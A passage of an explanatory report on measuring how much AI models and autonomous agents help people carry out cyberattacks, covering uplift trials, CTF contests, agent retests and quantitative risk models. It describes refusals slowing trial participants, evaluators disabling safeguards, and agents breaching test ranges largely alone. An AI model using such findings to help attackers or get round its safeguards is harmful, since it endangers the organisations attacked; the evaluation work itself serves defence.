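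|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44 points | 58 points |
| 39 | 32 points | 41 points |
| 78 | 22 points | 29 points |
| 250 | 13 points | 16 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points | 8 points |

The stricter significance level makes false positives less likely in a trial with several outcomes. Two tiers and three attack chains give six estimates of uplift. If the model had no effect and the six results were independent, there would be a 26% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. At the 0.5% level, the chance would be 3%.

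The disadvantage is that a stricter test misses more real effects. A false alarm can lead a developer to impose unnecessary restrictions, but in safety research a missed effect may be the worse mistake, because the developer can then release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends reporting the size of the effect with a confidence interval, which is more useful here than reporting only whether the effect is statistically significant.

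Suppose that 39 novices had AI and 39 did not, with success rates near 50%. An 18-point difference would then have a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 40 points, so AI could have slightly reduced success or greatly increased it. If the true uplift were 18 points, a trial of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about 36% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that uplift, researchers would need about 120 novices in each group. To have the same chance of detecting the 5-point uplift among technical participants, they would need almost 1,600 in each group.

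The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain because it subtracts one noisy estimate from another. If each tier had 39 people with AI and 39 without, the uplift for novices would have to exceed that for technical participants by about 45 points for the trial to detect the difference reliably. The observed gap was 13 points. Aguirre and colleagues call this "limited evidence" that novices gain more.

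The study by Basque and colleagues adds some support for the idea that models help novices more than skilled people, since only the novices improved significantly. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* also found that novices completed more phases with the model than without it, while experts completed fewer, but it did not randomly assign people to use the model. Skilled people are also likely to gain less on an easy exercise because they have less room to improve. If 90% of them succeed without the model, it can't raise their success rate by more than 10 percentage points.

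### When almost everybody fails

An exercise that is too hard can hide uplift even in a large trial. If an attack has eight independent steps, and a novice has a 60% chance of completing each one without a model and a 70% chance with one, then 1.7% of novices would complete the attack without the model and 5.8% with it. In groups of 78, one or two people would finish without the model and four or five with it, which is usually too small a difference to be statistically significant. A trial that counts only completed attacks would therefore probably not detect the improvement at each step.

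In the trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled how researchers build a virus from genetic material. Four of the 77 people with a language model (5.2%) completed the core workflow, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%; p = 0.759). So few people finished that a change in one person's result could have erased or doubled the difference.

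Hardly anyone completed RAND's harder chains. If the chatbots had enabled even a fifth of their users to complete one, about 16 of the 78 people with AI would have done so. The trial is therefore good evidence that 2025 chatbots did not make most of these people capable of such attacks.

A trial of 78 people can't rule out success in a small minority. Even if none of them finish, the true success rate could be almost 4%. At that rate, a single attacker would probably fail, but a thousand attackers would carry out about 40 successful attacks.

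Researchers can learn more from a hard exercise by counting the steps people complete, as Che and colleagues did. They can also do the earlier steps in advance and start everyone at the most difficult one, so that every participant provides evidence about it, not just the few who would have reached it. Aguirre and colleagues similarly recommend measuring mainly at bottlenecks, where a small uplift could soon lead to many more successful attacks.

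### Faster, among those who finished

Among people who completed a challenge in the RAND trial, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither result was statistically significant, and a larger sample would not remove a second reason for caution.

Even with random assignment, access to the model can change who finishes. In the earlier example with invented times, this made the speed-up look smaller than it was, but it can also make a speed-up look larger. Suppose each group has 100 novices, of whom 20 can complete the challenge on their own and another 18 can complete it only with AI.

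| Novices | Average time without AI | Average time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 who finish either way | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| 18 who finish only with AI | Do not finish | 1.3 hours |
| 62 who never finish | Do not finish | Do not finish |
| All who finish | 6 hours | 2.7 hours |

The 20 people who would have finished without AI, for whom a speed-up has a clear meaning, are only 1.5 times faster with it. Comparing all the finishers gives an apparent ratio of 2.2 because the other 18 lower the average time by handing the whole problem to the chatbot, while the more skilled people do some of the work themselves. RAND's ratio of 2.2 could therefore be too high or too low.

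Researchers can keep the benefit of random assignment by including everybody in the comparison. If the limit were 8 hours, they could count each person who doesn't finish as having used all 8. The average in the table would then fall from 7.6 hours to 6.0, a ratio of about 1.3. This ratio combines speed with the chance of finishing, but it compares the groups as they were randomly assigned. Researchers could also compare the share of people who have finished after each hour, which is similar to how Meta's significance test worked.

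Uplift on separate questions can have the same problem. Suppose that 50 of 100 people pass the first question without AI, and 70 of 100 pass it with AI. Of those who pass, 30 without AI (60%) and 38 with AI (54%) also pass the second question. The success rate on the second question is lower with AI only because AI let weaker people reach it, and 8 more people passed both questions with AI. To separate "onboarding" from "execution" uplift, researchers therefore have to account for who reached each question, or let everyone attempt each question whether or not they passed the one before.

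### Motivation, training and time

Participants know whether they have a model, unlike patients in a drug trial who may be taking a placebo. People without a model may feel disadvantaged and make less effort, while those with one may try harder because they expect it to help. Paskov and colleagues list these expectancy effects among the main difficulties of uplift studies. Being watched can also change how people work. One of Meta's volunteers waited for the model to finish its long answers because the observers might want the complete text, and felt that this slowed the work.

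Criminals may also be more persistent than volunteers. This could reduce uplift if they would eventually solve the problem without a model, or increase it if they spend the extra time getting better answers from one.

RAND suggested that AI motivated novices to continue, while Liu and colleagues found that people gave up more easily after losing their AI assistant. RAND's participants still had their chatbots, so these could both be true if people persist while the model helps and stop when it no longer does. Liu and colleagues didn't study hacking, so this explanation may not apply to it. If it does, the timing of refusals would matter, because a refusal halfway through an attack might discourage a novice who had relied on the model until then.

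Some people also get much more out of a chatbot than others. Meta gave its volunteers no guidance on how much to use the model, while Basque and colleagues looked for people who had used one for similar work. A trial that gives participants no training estimates what people gain with their present habits. Teaching them to use the model well gives an estimate of what a more practised attacker might gain, which is more useful for planning because attackers will have time to practise.

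Time limits can hide uplift or exaggerate it. If a novice would need two weeks to complete an attack alone and two days with a model, the novice will fail an eight-hour trial either way. If the novice would instead need 70 minutes alone and 50 minutes with the model, the novice will fail a one-hour trial alone and succeed with the model, even though the model saves only 20 minutes. Trials with a fixed deadline therefore measure what people can do by that deadline, whereas most attackers don't have one.

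### What refusals did to the participants

In the RAND trial, about 39 of the 78 people with AI had requests refused, and about 16 of them needed three or more follow-ups, which made them less efficient.

Refusals can't fully explain why people failed on the harder chains. About 39 people with AI met no refusals, and hardly anyone in the trial finished those chains. In Meta's earlier study, the model had no moderation, yet no novice completed an easy challenge within the hour.

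Comparing the RAND participants who met refusals with those who didn't would not reliably measure the effect of the safeguards, because that comparison isn't randomised either. People who get further into an attack have more reason to ask about exploiting a vulnerability, so they may be more likely to trigger a refusal. Those who met refusals might therefore have done better on average, even if the refusals slowed them down.

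A trial could measure the effect properly with three groups: one with no model, one with the model and its usual safeguards, and one with the same model and its safeguards disabled. If their success rates were 20%, 30% and 45%, the model's full uplift would be 25 points and the safeguards would prevent 15 of them. The third group would need strict supervision. The trial would also need more participants, since groups of 78 are far too small to reliably detect the 10-point difference between the first two groups.

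### How quickly a trial ages

The RAND trial finished in January 2026, and RAND published it on 28 May, when the newest chatbots in the trial were about nine months old. At the pace AISI had estimated in February, the length of hacking task a model could complete would have almost quadrupled in those nine months. Sperisen and colleagues had already found that agents running on newer models could solve each of the trial's challenges in under an hour.

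An AI provider may also update its model or filters between one participant's session and the next, so participants in the same trial may not all receive the same treatment. Paskov and colleagues classify this as a problem specific to language models, with little precedent in other kinds of trial. One solution they heard from researchers is to use a fixed version of the model throughout, though that version will become outdated if the trial takes long enough.

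The RAND trial measured what particular people achieved with 2025 chatbots, and the age of those models doesn't make its results wrong. *Principles and Guidelines* advises treating any single trial as evidence about one such combination of people and models. It would be a mistake to use the RAND trial's small or uncertain effects to estimate what attackers can gain from AI now.

A newer design makes results easier to update. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same AI training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

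This pilot study was on AI research, so it doesn't estimate uplift in hacking, but its design avoids two of the problems in the cyber trials. Nobody has to work without AI, so there is no control group that might secretly use a chatbot. The outcome is a running score instead of a finishing time, so the researchers can include people who make only partial progress.

The design can't show how much either model adds to a web search unless researchers combine its results with those of an older trial on the same task. If Opus 4.6 raised the success rate by 15 points over a search engine, and Fable 5 raised it by another 20 points over Opus 4.6, the newer model's total uplift would be 35 points, provided that the two trials had similar participants and conditions. The task also has to be hard enough for the newer model to improve on the older one's results. RAND's challenges are no longer hard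 enough for agents.

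## What changes when the model does the work instead of advising?

In RAND's trial, Aguirre and colleagues found little significant uplift from 2025 chatbots, and hardly anyone finished the harder attack chains in eight hours. In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues reported giving the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Its instructions were simple and contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

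Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. But they tested the agent, not a new group of novices, and they acknowledge that installing it may daunt some non-technical people, even with a chatbot to help. If 70% of novices got the agent running and it then succeeded 95% of the time, about two thirds of all the novices would solve a challenge. The retest provides evidence about the agent's success rate, but not about how many novices could get it running.

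The low cost may also be slightly misleading, because one model saved time and money by finding and using progress that a different model had already made on a target. Evaluators who want to know the cost of a fresh attack have to reset the target between runs. RAND also warns that a company that cleans up only partly after a break-in could give the next attacker's agent a head start.

### Separating the model from the agent

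The retest used newer models than the trial, and the agent could run commands and read the results, which participants had done by hand in the trial. The agent also decided what to try next, so the person supervised the attack instead of carrying it out. Because these changes were made together, comparing the two tests can't show how much each one contributed. To find out, RAND would have needed at least two more tests, one with the 2025 models running as agents and one with the 2026 models as chatbots for novices.

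A contest at William & Mary, an American university, provides part of the missing comparison, though with different challenges. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-hour CTF with 17 previously unpublished challenges. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study. Most were undergraduates, and 17 had never entered a CTF. Participants could use a chat assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 or Haiku 3.5. The researchers also gave the challenges to four autonomous agents, each with the same three models and up to three attempts per challenge.

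The table shows how many of the 17 challenges each combination solved. Researchers built the first two agents specifically for CTFs, and the last agent is proprietary.

| Agent | Haiku 3.5 | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench agent | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Proprietary agent | 3 | 10 | 12 |

Better scaffolding helped much more with a stronger model. Replacing the Cybench agent with the proprietary one solved 2 more challenges with Haiku 3.5 and 9 more with Sonnet 4.5. The two stronger agents could install tools as needed and use the command line directly, while the other two had custom or fixed sets of tools. Some of RAND's participants had used Opus 4.1 as a chatbot, and Claude Code solved almost half of the challenges with the same model. So agents could already do a lot with 2025 models, and the newer models and the scaffolding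 probably both contributed to RAND's result.

The best combination scored 4,900 of the 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost $96.32. It reached that score after running for about four hours. Its average times for all 17 challenges add up to nearly 15 hours, presumably because it kept working on the five it never solved.

Second place is impressive, but it was the best result of 12 combinations, and the median one solved only 3 or 4 challenges. The ranking also doesn't measure uplift, because everyone in the study could use the chat assistant and there was no randomly assigned group without it.

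### The person as the bottleneck

Tang and colleagues collected 2,299 chat messages from 38 of the participants. Before the contest, most people had said they preferred to understand a command fully before running it. In practice, they typically ran what the assistant suggested and pasted back the output, with a median gap of 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its commands. The most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask for a solution, which left the person mostly copying text between the model and the computer.

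People with more AI experience succeeded at 62% of the tasks whose outcome was clear from the logs, compared with 27% for those with little. The experienced users gave the model error messages, observations and ideas about where the vulnerability might be. Less experienced users gave it too little context and often pursued a mistaken approach for a long time. After asking for a complete solution, the weakest teams asked for the same thing again 23% of the time, apparently hoping that another attempt would work.

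Tang and colleagues conclude that poor prompting, more than the models' reasoning, often limited how many challenges people solved. The agents' results with the same models support this. But an agent also works faster than a person with a chat window, reads all the output and doesn't get tired, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the agents' advantage came from better prompts.

The study also reports that AI skill partly made up for a lack of security knowledge. It found that 64% of people with little security expertise but a lot of AI expertise achieved intermediate or high scores, while 85% of those with little of either solved one challenge or none. But the researchers measured AI expertise by how many security challenges people said they had already solved with AI. Someone who has solved more than five has practised hacking as well as prompting, so the result doesn't show that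 a skilled chatbot user with no hacking experience would do as well.

A skilled person could still improve on the best agent. With occasional help from its developers, the agent solved two of the five challenges it had failed, which raised its score to 5,700 and would have won the contest. In one case, it had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a graphical display, which its environment lacked. Someone with reverse-engineering experience told it to examine the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested looking at more of the program. The agent might have solved one of these challenges on another unaided attempt, so the help may not account for all of the improvement.

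### NeuroGrid

In November 2025, Hack The Box compared 120 teams using agents under human direction with 958 human-only teams in its NeuroGrid contest. The results, reported in its *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, seem to show both that weaker teams gained the most from the agents and that elite teams did.

| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, relative to human-only teams | Extra speed with AI |
|---|---|---|
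| All | 3.2 times | 43% |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | Not given |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 186% |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 312% |

The AI-assisted teams' advantage in solve rate shrank towards the top of the ranking, but their advantage in speed grew. Part of the shrinkage was unavoidable because the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, a score no AI-assisted team could have beaten. The best AI-assisted team solved 32.

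The figure of 3.2 also depends on Hack The Box's method. For each challenge, the company divided the solve rate with AI by the rate without it, then averaged these ratios, so a challenge that hardly any human-only team solved can raise the average a lot. On "very easy" challenges, the rates were 42.6% with AI and 19.1% without, a difference of 23.5 points and a ratio of 2.2. On "easy" ones, they were 20.1% and 5.9%, a smaller difference (14.2 points) but a larger ratio (3.4). Many human-only teams may also have entered casually, since 54% of them solved nothing, compared with 27% of the teams with AI.

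The speed figures are less consistent. IT Brief New Zealand reports that lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI-assisted teams were marginally slower on average across all teams that solved challenges, whereas Hack The Box's briefing reports that they were 43% faster. The briefing uses median times, so both could be true if a few very slow teams raised the average.

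A more basic problem is that Hack The Box sorted teams by how they finished rather than by how skilled they were beforehand, so a team of beginners with an excellent agent could count as elite. Some of the apparent benefit of expertise may come from having a better agent. The elite AI group also had only six teams, if the company took the top 5% of each group separately.

Teams chose whether to use AI, so even a careful ranking would not isolate AI's effect. Hack The Box also sells cybersecurity training and recommends that companies train their staff to direct agents. That doesn't make its data wrong, but it is a reason to want figures broken down by prior experience from another source.

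Hack The Box is more cautious in *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, a later brief on its 2026 contest for business teams. The brief reports that 17 of the top 25 teams had designated agent accounts, but says this does not prove agents caused the better performance. The count also misses people who used AI from their own accounts.

### One novice and one agent

Cybersecurity AI (CAI) won NeuroGrid's $50,000 prize, according to *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026), a paper by its developers. With an earlier system, PentestGPT, a person had to run the tools, but CAI runs them itself. Its developers say it matches or exceeds human speed but not human strategic reasoning.

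*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) follows one student who learned to solve CTFs with CAI. The student, who co-wrote the paper, had about six years' experience operating and engineering computer systems but had never entered a CTF. After practising on other challenges, she tried five from an Austrian competition. For comparison, 29 people who had attempted the same competition filled in a questionnaire, but only 4 to 18 of them reported results for each challenge.

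She solved four of the five challenges. On a beginner's challenge she took 7 hours, compared with an average of 1.8 for the others, partly because CAI could not use one of its tools properly and she had to do some of the work by hand. On the hardest she took 4 hours, compared with an average of 7.7. She made more attempts than average at every challenge but spent less time on each attempt. She failed to solve one challenge after 20 attempts and 10 hours, and three of the four other people who reported on it did not solve it either.

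A study of one person can't show how she would have done without the agent, and the comparison group reported its own times from memory. Many of its members had used AI too, though only 10% of those surveyed used autonomous agents. The study is more useful for describing what the agent supplied. The student had found hacking contests intimidating because she didn't know where to start, and CAI gave her a list of possible approaches and an order to try them in. This resembles the onboarding uplift in RAND's trial. She was using Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7, which were old when the study appeared, and she still had to check the agent's suggestions and redirect it.

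### Do novices or experts gain most?

The experiments seem to disagree about who benefits.

| Evidence | The model's part | Who appeared to benefit more |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's trial | Advised | Novices, by 18 points against 5, though neither result was significant |
| Randomised study of reverse engineering | Advised | Novices, in understanding gained per minute |
| William & Mary contest | Mostly advised | People with AI and security experience scored highest |
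| NeuroGrid, solve rate | Acted under human direction | Lower-ranked teams |
| NeuroGrid, speed | Acted under human direction | Top-ranked teams |
| RAND's retest | Acted almost alone | No groups compared, but almost no skill needed |

Some of this disagreement comes from comparing how well people score with a model to how much the model improves their scores. The experienced people at William & Mary got the highest scores, but they might have done so without AI too, so their scores don't measure how much the model helped them.

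People often reconcile the remaining results by saying that skill helps users benefit from a model's advice but isn't needed when the model does the work. A chatbot's user has to ask good questions and act on the answers, so a skilled user should get more out of it. An agent does both itself, so anyone who can start it should get the same result. This explanation fits RAND's retest and the contrast between the novices who struggled at William & Mary and the agents that ran on the same models.

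In the two randomised studies of advice, by contrast, novices seemed to gain more than skilled people. A novice may use advice badly and still gain more, because an expert already knows most of it. Skill still helped when the model did the work. At William & Mary, someone with the right experience got the best agent past an obstacle that had stopped it. Having an agent was also not enough for the lower-ranked NeuroGrid teams that got stuck in loops.

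How hard the target is for the agent probably explains more. If the agent can finish the attack alone, a novice goes from almost certain failure to likely success, while an expert has less to gain. If it can't, the novice is still stuck, but the expert can let the agent do the routine work and step in where it fails. The invented figures below show how the larger gain can shift from novices to experts.

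| Target | Agent alone | Novice without → with the agent | Expert without → with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the agent's reach | 90% | 5% → 90% | 70% → 95% |
| Just beyond its reach | 5% | 0% → 5% | 20% → 60% |

On the easier target, the novice gains 85 percentage points and the expert 25. On the harder one, the novice gains 5 and the expert 40. A contest with both kinds of target could therefore show a larger gain for novices or for experts, depending on the mix.

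Anthropic says that some of its engineers with no formal security training asked Claude Mythos Preview to look for serious vulnerabilities overnight and found a complete, working exploit in the morning. Those engineers were hardly typical novices, and the company doesn't say how many such attempts produced nothing. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that models do best on widely used software like that in their training data, and are likely to be weakest on industrial control systems, medical devices and older specialised equipment. An attacker who already understands such equipment could use the model to find vulnerabilities that neither would have found alone.

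The argument that experts will gain most on unusual targets is reasonable, but the essay doesn't test it, and agents have quickly become able to attack more targets on their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguished models that assist from models that execute, and judged that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, as quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. By December, AISI had seen two models break into Zero Energy, its hardest range, without human help. Once agents can attack a target on their own, novices are likely to replace experts as the people who gain most on it.

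### What to measure when the person supplies only a goal

Once an agent can complete an attack alone, human uplift describes the danger poorly. A novice gets more uplift from such an agent than an expert does, but both are equally likely to break in when they use it. A trial with hundreds of people would mostly measure what they could do without the agent and how many of them could install it.

A more useful question is what a person must contribute for the attack to succeed, say, half the time. The main contributions are skill, money and supervision, and evaluators can measure all three.

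Evaluators could measure the skill an attack requires by first giving the agent only a goal in everyday language. If the agent fails, they could add general advice that an apprentice might offer, then detailed direction from an expert. The least expert instructions that reach a 50% success rate indicate the skill required. In RAND's retest, plain requests were enough. They were also often enough for the real attacker described in Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*.

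The cost per success should include failed attempts. The best agent at William & Mary cost about $96 to run and solved 12 challenges, or $8 per success. More than half of the money went on five miscellaneous challenges, of which it solved only two. An attacker with a little skill, enough to recognise unpromising targets early, would have paid much less per success.

Supervision is how often a person has to step in and how long they spend on it. RAND's agent needed hardly any. In the reverse-engineering challenge at William & Mary, three short interventions were enough, but they came from someone with relevant experience. Evaluators should therefore record what the person had to know as well as how often they stepped in.

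An attacker using an agent can often trade off money against expertise. Suppose the agent succeeds in 10% of unsupervised attempts, each costing $10, and an expert who spends 10 minutes on an attempt can raise the success rate to 50%. On average, a success then takes ten attempts and $100 without supervision, or two attempts, $20 and 20 minutes of an expert's time with it. This assumes that failures are independent and that the victim doesn't notice them.

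The amount of supervision an agent needs also limits how many attacks one person can run. With two hours a day, the expert in this example can succeed six times for $120. An unsupervised agent doesn't have this limit, and $6,000 would buy 60 successes. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) argues that contests between people and agents miss the most important marginal risk, because agents are fast and an attacker can run many copies at once.

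The true minimum requirements for an attack may be lower than the lowest that evaluators find. If a plain request works, expertise was clearly unnecessary, but if it fails, another agent or a few more attempts might still have succeeded. Evaluators also do some of the attacker's work. They choose a vulnerable target, set up the agent, define a flag that shows when it has succeeded, and may remove the safeguards. A real attacker has to find a suitable victim, get access to a capable model, and work out which stolen files are valuable.

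Human trials can show whether novices manage those parts. They are also needed for targets an agent can't compromise alone, where success may depend mostly on a person's skill. The most informative design would test people alone, the agent alone, and people with the agent on the same targets. The difference between the last two results is what the people add, which could be negative if a novice interrupts an agent that was about to succeed.

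## How do researchers get from test results to an estimate of harm?

Hacking tests measure what a model achieves against a practice target, so a model's score can double without any change in the damage attackers do. Damage also depends on how many attackers use the model, how many victims they attack, how much each break-in costs, and how well the victims defend themselves. Researchers have to estimate most of these factors from other evidence.

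### Adoption and impact

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who work at Cisco, start from the three usual parts of a risk assessment: identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating how bad the consequences would be. A benchmark identifies the hazard and helps estimate how often it will occur, since attackers are more likely to use a tool that works, but it doesn't help estimate how bad the consequences would be.

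To estimate frequency, researchers would also ask why an attacker might adopt the tool. It might cut costs, allow many attacks at once, require little expertise, or get past defences at least as well as the old method. To estimate impact, they would ask who would use it and for what, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it enables people to attack who could not before.

A high score on a phishing benchmark can be misleading. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a benchmark that gives convincing emails higher scores is measuring a quality these scammers don't want.

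One case study is about people who use a chatbot for small technical tasks during an attack. The researchers wrote 100 questions in the neutral style of a working programmer and checked the answers automatically. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered between 90% and 99% of the questions, but only 33% to 55% of the answers were correct. The same models complied with 8% to 34% of a set of openly criminal requests from HarmBench, so their safeguards looked much stronger on that benchmark.

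Lukošiūtė and Swanda nevertheless judged the risk to be moderate. The chatbots made attackers somewhat faster, but they did not greatly reduce costs, enable new kinds of attack or let complete novices carry out an entire attack. Because this estimate rests on judgement rather than calculation, another analyst could weigh the same factors differently. The estimate would also change for newer systems. The agent in RAND's retest was cheap and needed hardly any skill from its user, so at least two of the reasons for adoption now apply much more strongly.

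One objection is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will adopt, so evaluators should test broadly and treat the results as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their list of factors is incomplete but reply that researchers have limited time and need a way to choose what to study.

### Finding the bottleneck

Even if attackers do adopt a model, it adds little if it improves only the easy steps of an attack chain, and an average test score can hide this. Take an invented chain with five steps, where the attacker has a 90% chance of success at each of the first four and a 10% chance at the fifth:

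0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 6.6%

| Improvement from the model | Average success rate per step | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 6.6% |
| One easy step becomes certain | 76% | 7.3% |
| All four easy steps become certain | 82% | 10% |
| The hard step rises from 10% to 30% | 78% | 19.7% |

A benchmark that averaged the five steps would rank the third model above the fourth, although the fourth makes the attack almost twice as likely to succeed. Raising a step's success rate from p to q multiplies the whole attack's chance of success by q/p. Improving an easy step can therefore multiply that chance by at most 1.1, while improving the hard step can multiply it by up to 10.

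Rodriguez and colleagues developed a method for finding the hard steps in real attacks. They began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. From these they chose seven representative types of attack chain, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, which they compare to the basket of groceries used to measure inflation. They then looked for the bottlenecks in each chain where AI could cut attackers' costs most.

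Rodriguez and colleagues also commissioned 50 new challenges aimed at the bottlenecks. In early 2025, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of them, including 6 of the 8 easy ones, but none of the 12 hard ones. It solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection and related skills, but only about 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. They concluded that the model could not carry out a complete attack or give significant help with a high-impact one.

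Those results are out of date. In Irregular's short tasks, GPT-6 Astra was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at evading detection. Exploitation was the weakest skill in 2025 and had become one of the strongest, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks are different. Researchers therefore need to repeat any analysis of bottlenecks as models improve, which Rodriguez and colleagues also recommend.

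The 12,000 records show where attackers tried to use AI, which may not be where it helped them. Google's analysis of AI misuse drew on how known hacking groups used its Gemini models, and such data would not include an attacker running an open-weight model offline.

### From one target to fifty

A 6.6% chance of success sounds low, but an attacker can try more than one target. With 50 targets:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − 0.066)^50 ≈ 97%

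On average, about three of the 50 attacks would succeed. Someone with time to attack only five targets would have a 29% chance of at least one success. A model that let them attack ten times as many, without making any step easier, would raise that chance to 97%.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result against one target doesn't change the odds against the next. Real attempts often aren't independent. For example, the hard step might depend on a single exploit that has a 10% chance of working against all 50 targets and a 90% chance of working against none. The attacker then has only about a 10% chance of any success, although the average number of successes is still about three. The attempts also stop being independent if the first victims warn the others.

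Whether anybody makes the 50 attempts depends partly on money. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) start from the rule that criminals attack when they expect to gain more than they spend, then factor in the limited supply of skilled people and the fear of prosecution. If a successful attack would bring in $5,000, an attempt with a 6.6% chance of success is worth about $330. An attempt that needs $1,000 of skilled labour would lose money, but a $20 attempt using an agent would be profitable. The number of attacks could therefore jump when the cost falls below $330, even if the success rate stays at 6.6%. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* predicts that attackers will turn to unusual or custom-built systems that were previously not worth the manual effort.

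### Putting a figure on the damage

SaferAI, a research organisation, has tried to combine all these factors in nine risk models, the source of the terms "efficacy uplift" and "volume uplift". Each covers a different scenario, from amateurs sending phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states. The basic formula is:

Expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

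One scenario is an attack on small businesses with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. SaferAI assumed that without AI, 10 criminal groups would each make 200 attempts a year. Each attempt would have a 6.4% chance of success, and each success would cause about $0.8 million of damage, for a total of roughly $102 million a year. Most of the damage is the cost of recovery, since SaferAI assumed that only 30% of victims pay the ransom.

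*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate the risk with AI from this baseline. The researchers first choose measurable signs of a model's ability. For cyberattacks, they used Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. Experts then estimate how a model that can solve tasks up to a certain difficulty would change each factor, such as an attacker's chance of getting into a company's network. They give a best guess and a plausible range, discuss their reasons and revise their answers. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and multiplies them, which gives a spread of possible damage instead of a single figure.

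Nine cybersecurity experts took part. Estimating one scenario this way took eight weeks and cost $10,000, so SaferAI used human experts only for ransomware against small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, it had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented specialists.

By the models' estimates, the AI of late 2025 increased the risk in most scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. SaferAI also used the simulated experts to estimate yearly damage in the ransomware scenario. Their most likely figure was $103 million with late-2025 AI and $196 million, or 1.9 times as much, with AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. But the range for late-2025 AI was about $9 million to $1.7 billion, so the uncertainty is far larger than the difference between the two levels of AI. The human experts estimated much larger increases in risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

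The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Such errors compound because the formula multiplies the quantities. If the estimates for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success are each half the correct value, the total is an eighth of the correct value.

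The estimators also made mistakes of logic. They sometimes estimated less uplift from a stronger AI than from a weaker one, even though the stronger one could do everything the weaker one could and solve harder tasks too. They also estimated that late-2025 AI reduced the risk from state espionage and from ransomware against large companies. One reason they gave, which is plausible, was that an unreliable tool could hinder a skilled attacker. Another cause was that their ranges were narrower than the baseline's. If a typical attack costs $1 million but one in ten costs $10 million, the average is $1.9 million. An estimator who raises the typical cost to $1.2 million but forgets the rare expensive attacks lowers the average.

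The number of attempts per attacker was never the biggest cause of a change in risk in the models. The simulated experts thought that policing and a lack of infrastructure would limit the number of attempts. This is only weak reassurance, because they tended to underestimate this kind of quantity. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure with AI that was only a third of the baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline.

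SaferAI presents the results as illustrations, not forecasts. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, its summary of the work, acknowledges that SaferAI has not yet checked the models against real incidents, and that the models treat risk factors as independent and defences as unchanging. The summary also reports that the main bottlenecks shifted as AI improved. Without AI, ransomware attackers had more trouble gaining extra permissions than moving to other machines on the network, but with late-2025 AI, moving to other machines was harder.

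In the comments on the summary, a reader called Fabien asked whether experts should estimate the total damage directly. Attacks might multiply once they became profitable, for example, and companies might spend more on defence as their losses grew. An expert estimating the total can allow for both effects, which a chain of separate estimates leaves out. SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a detailed model shows where the risk comes from. Fabien answered that if experts agree on the narrow questions but still disagree about the total, they must disagree with the model that connects the two.

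Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), used both methods in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. Worms are malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves. They estimate that two worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively. Both worms used powerful exploits that a US intelligence agency had developed, and both appeared within two months of the exploits leaking. This suggests that developing the exploits had been the bottleneck, since other attackers did the rest quickly once they had them.

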